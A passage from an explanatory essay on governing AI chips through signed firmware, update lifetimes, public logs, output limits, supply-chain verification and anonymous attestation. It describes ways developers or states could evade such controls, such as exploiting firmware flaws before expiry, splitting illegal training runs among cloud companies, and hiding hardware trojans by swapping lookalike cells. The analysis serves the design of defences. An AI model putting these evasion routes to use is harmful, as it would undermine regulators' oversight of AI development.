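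The number of signatures required affects both security and speed. Suppose each of three approvers has a 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and a 5 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign an urgent repair. If these events are independent, the results are as follows.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can sign an update | Chance that an urgent repair fails |
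|---|---|---|
| One, from a sole approver | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| Any two of three | About 1 in 3,400 | 0.7% |
| All three | 1 in a million | 14% |

Requiring two of three approvers is better than having a sole approver on both counts. But it lets two approvers overrule the third, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without a veto, the others could agree on a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly in one country.

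A state with a veto might discover a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the fix to keep its advantage. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to important states. Requiring several signatures also doesn't help if every approver overlooks the same flaw.

Approving a new version is also useless if owners can keep the old one. Aarne and Petrie would give each version a limited lifetime, for example three months, after which the chip locks down until its owner installs a newer version. Since 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, a developer who discovered a flaw just after an update could finish three illegal runs before the faulty version expired. A lifetime of one month, which they suggest for the earliest versions, would leave time for only one run.

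Short lifetimes make disagreements more dangerous, because every chip would stop if the approvers failed to agree on the next version in time. The hospital would then lose the use of its chips because governments disagreed. To avoid this, a majority of approvers, or even a single one, could be allowed to extend the current version. But an approver could then publicly sign a stricter version while secretly extending the old one for its own data centres. Chips could attest which version they run, but a state could claim that it had lost the ones that didn't report.

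Licences should work the opposite way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. No single government could then switch off another country's chips, even though changing the rules would require every government's consent. But one lenient state could keep licensing a chip that all the others wanted to stop.

### Limiting what a signature can do

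Other remedies accept that somebody will sign a bad update and try to expose it or limit the harm.

**Public designs** let outsiders search for mistakes like Clipper's checksum. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for a root of trust, as possible starting points. Outsiders can still miss a deliberate weakness, and they cite the suspicion that the NSA hid weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the system together and justify each choice, so that a choice without a good reason would stand out. This works better for code than for seals, whose security is harder to prove.

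**Public logs** list the hash of every firmware version that the approvers have signed. The chip installs a version only if it comes with proof that its hash is in the log, so nobody can quietly send a special version to the hospital's chips alone. If the log is a tree in which each hash covers the two below it, the proof for one entry among a million needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. But a hash doesn't show what the firmware does, so reviewers also need the source code and a reproducible build. Several independent bodies should sign the log, or its keeper could show one list to the chip and another to the public.

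**Fixed limits on output** restrict what any update can make the chip send. For example, a circuit that no update can change might let the meter send only 32 bytes a day to the regulator. Malicious firmware could then leak less than 12 kilobytes a year by this route, though one day's message could hold an encryption key. The limit does little to constrain a guarantee processor in the network card, because that processor could hide stolen data in the customer's ordinary traffic. It also prevents the regulator from collecting more information later, even with good reason.

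**A right to refuse** would let owners reject an update but lose some of the chip's functions. Aarne and Petrie describe a "baseline ruleset" to which a chip returns when its firmware expires. Small clusters with slow outside connections could still run anything, so the hospital could reject a suspicious update and keep analysing scans. A developer who refused could no longer use 5,000 chips together. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but think it would be very difficult to build into early versions. An owner who refuses also keeps any flaws the update would have fixed, and a determined developer might link many small clusters to get around the limit.

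When the hospital rents its chips, the cloud company decides which updates to install. The hospital can still protect itself by releasing its decryption key only to firmware that an auditor it trusts has approved. This prevents a bad version from decrypting future records, as long as the operator can't change the firmware during a job.

The three cases in the table show how differently these remedies work. The first two are historical, and the third is what the hospital fears most.

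| Remedy | Clipper's weak checksum | The 2021 mining driver | An update that copies patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several signatures | Only if an approver noticed it | Probably stopped, if an approver tested the limit | Stopped, unless the approvers colluded or missed it |
| Public design | Probably found before sale | Not stopped | Found only if reviewers also had the update's code |
| Public log | No effect | Recorded but not stopped | Visible, but only to people who examined the entry |
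| Fixed limit on output | No effect | No effect | Stopped only if there was no other way out |
| Right to refuse | No effect | No effect, since miners wanted the driver | Stopped for customers who became suspicious in time |

Of these remedies, only requiring several signatures does much to prevent an update that lifts a restriction, because the chip's owner has no reason to expose or refuse such an update. The others mainly protect customers.

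### Does the chip match its published design?

All of these remedies assume that the chip checks signatures as its design specifies. Most chip designers send their files to another company for manufacture, and somebody could change them on the way or in the factory. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to detect this and finds that none is sufficient on its own. According to a summary by Cankaya and colleagues, the threats it covers include malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, changes to the chip's chemical doping, and replacement of the silicon inside the package. No update can repair any of these once the chip is in use.

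*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) shows how inspecting a finished chip under an electron microscope can miss tampering. Designers assemble chips from a library of small standard circuits called cells. The researchers compared images of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and in every library found cells that did different things but looked the same, or almost the same, from the back. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. An attacker with access to the design files could swap one for the other without adding any circuitry.

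Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to build a backdoor into Ibex, an open processor design that OpenTitan also uses. The backdoor gave a program privileges it should not have had and was invisible in images like the ones they studied. The chip with the smallest features had markedly more lookalike cells than the others. AI chips have much smaller features still, but the researchers didn't test any. A guarantee processor might be easier to check if its makers used an older process with larger features, but it would be slower.

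Designers can defend against this attack by identifying the lookalike cells in advance and avoiding them, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. More sensitive imaging might also distinguish some of the cells, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive. Neither method rules out the other kinds of tampering.

Inspection also destroys the chip, so a verifier can examine only a sample, and never the chips that go into the data centre. If the attacker changed the design files, every chip has the fault and one good inspection could find it. But if the attacker replaced one chip in a thousand, a verifier who took 100 apart would miss all the replacements about 90 per cent of the time.

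Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks carried out by neutral authorities, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. Large buyers seem to want outside help too. According to *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), speakers from Google and Microsoft said at a meeting in January 2026 that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone.

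Rival states could instead put two security processors in each device, one from each side. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which both must produce the same output, or the device locks down. A backdoor in one processor would then be little use without a matching one in the other. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps one enclosure nested inside another. The cost of the security hardware might also double, for example from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent.

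*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* avoids the problem by having guards and inspectors check that each side's equipment is correctly installed, rather than relying on signing keys or seals alone. Each side could then update its own devices without the other's signature, because the other side would monitor what those devices sent. Such a system can detect a breach but can't prevent the AI chips from being used in one.

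### Recognising a chip but not its customer

Direct anonymous attestation lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The maker gives each chip a credential, a signature on a secret that only that chip holds. When challenged, the chip gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a credential, without showing the credential itself. The same public key verifies the proofs of every chip in the group, so a verifier can't tell the chips apart or recognise one that it has seen before.

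This is enough for the hospital, which only wants to know that the chip is real. A regulator needs to tell individual chips apart, because a licence has to apply to only one chip and a location check has to show where a particular chip is. A stolen credential would also do more damage, since the thief could use it to imitate any number of different chips.

As a compromise, a variant of the method has the chip combine its secret with a label, such as the current month, to produce a pseudonym. A chip always gives the same pseudonym for the same label, but nobody can link its pseudonyms for different labels. A regulator could then confirm that 10,000 different genuine chips had answered from near a landmark in March, without learning their serial numbers. A stolen credential would add only one chip to the count. But if only 9,990 answered, the regulator couldn't tell whether the missing ten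 were the ones the operator had reported as broken. To find out, it would have to ask for the chips' identities, or do without anonymity from the start.

For most rules, it is probably simpler to let the regulator identify the chips but not the customers. The regulator would keep a register of each chip's owner and location, and the cloud company would keep a record of who used which chip and when. Each day, the cloud company would send the regulator a commitment to every entry in that record. If a chip's readings looked suspicious, the regulator could ask for that chip's entries from the days in question and check them against the commitments. The hospital's name would stay private unless it had used that chip on one of those days.

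The chip can also show a different pseudonym to each customer, so two customers can't compare attestations and discover that they shared a machine. These measures don't help a hospital that owns its server, because anyone who can look up the chip's owner also learns who the customer is.

Hiding customers makes it easier for a developer to split an illegal run among several cloud companies. Pseudonyms could help here as well if every large customer needed its own credential, which would give it the same pseudonym at every cloud company for an agreed period. Each company would report the chip-hours used under each pseudonym, and the regulator could add them up and ask for a customer's name only when that customer's total came near the threshold. The period would have to cover a whole training run, which would also give the regulator a longer record of each customer's activity. Cryptography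 can't detect whether two applicants are front companies for the same developer, so whoever issued the credentials would still have to check.
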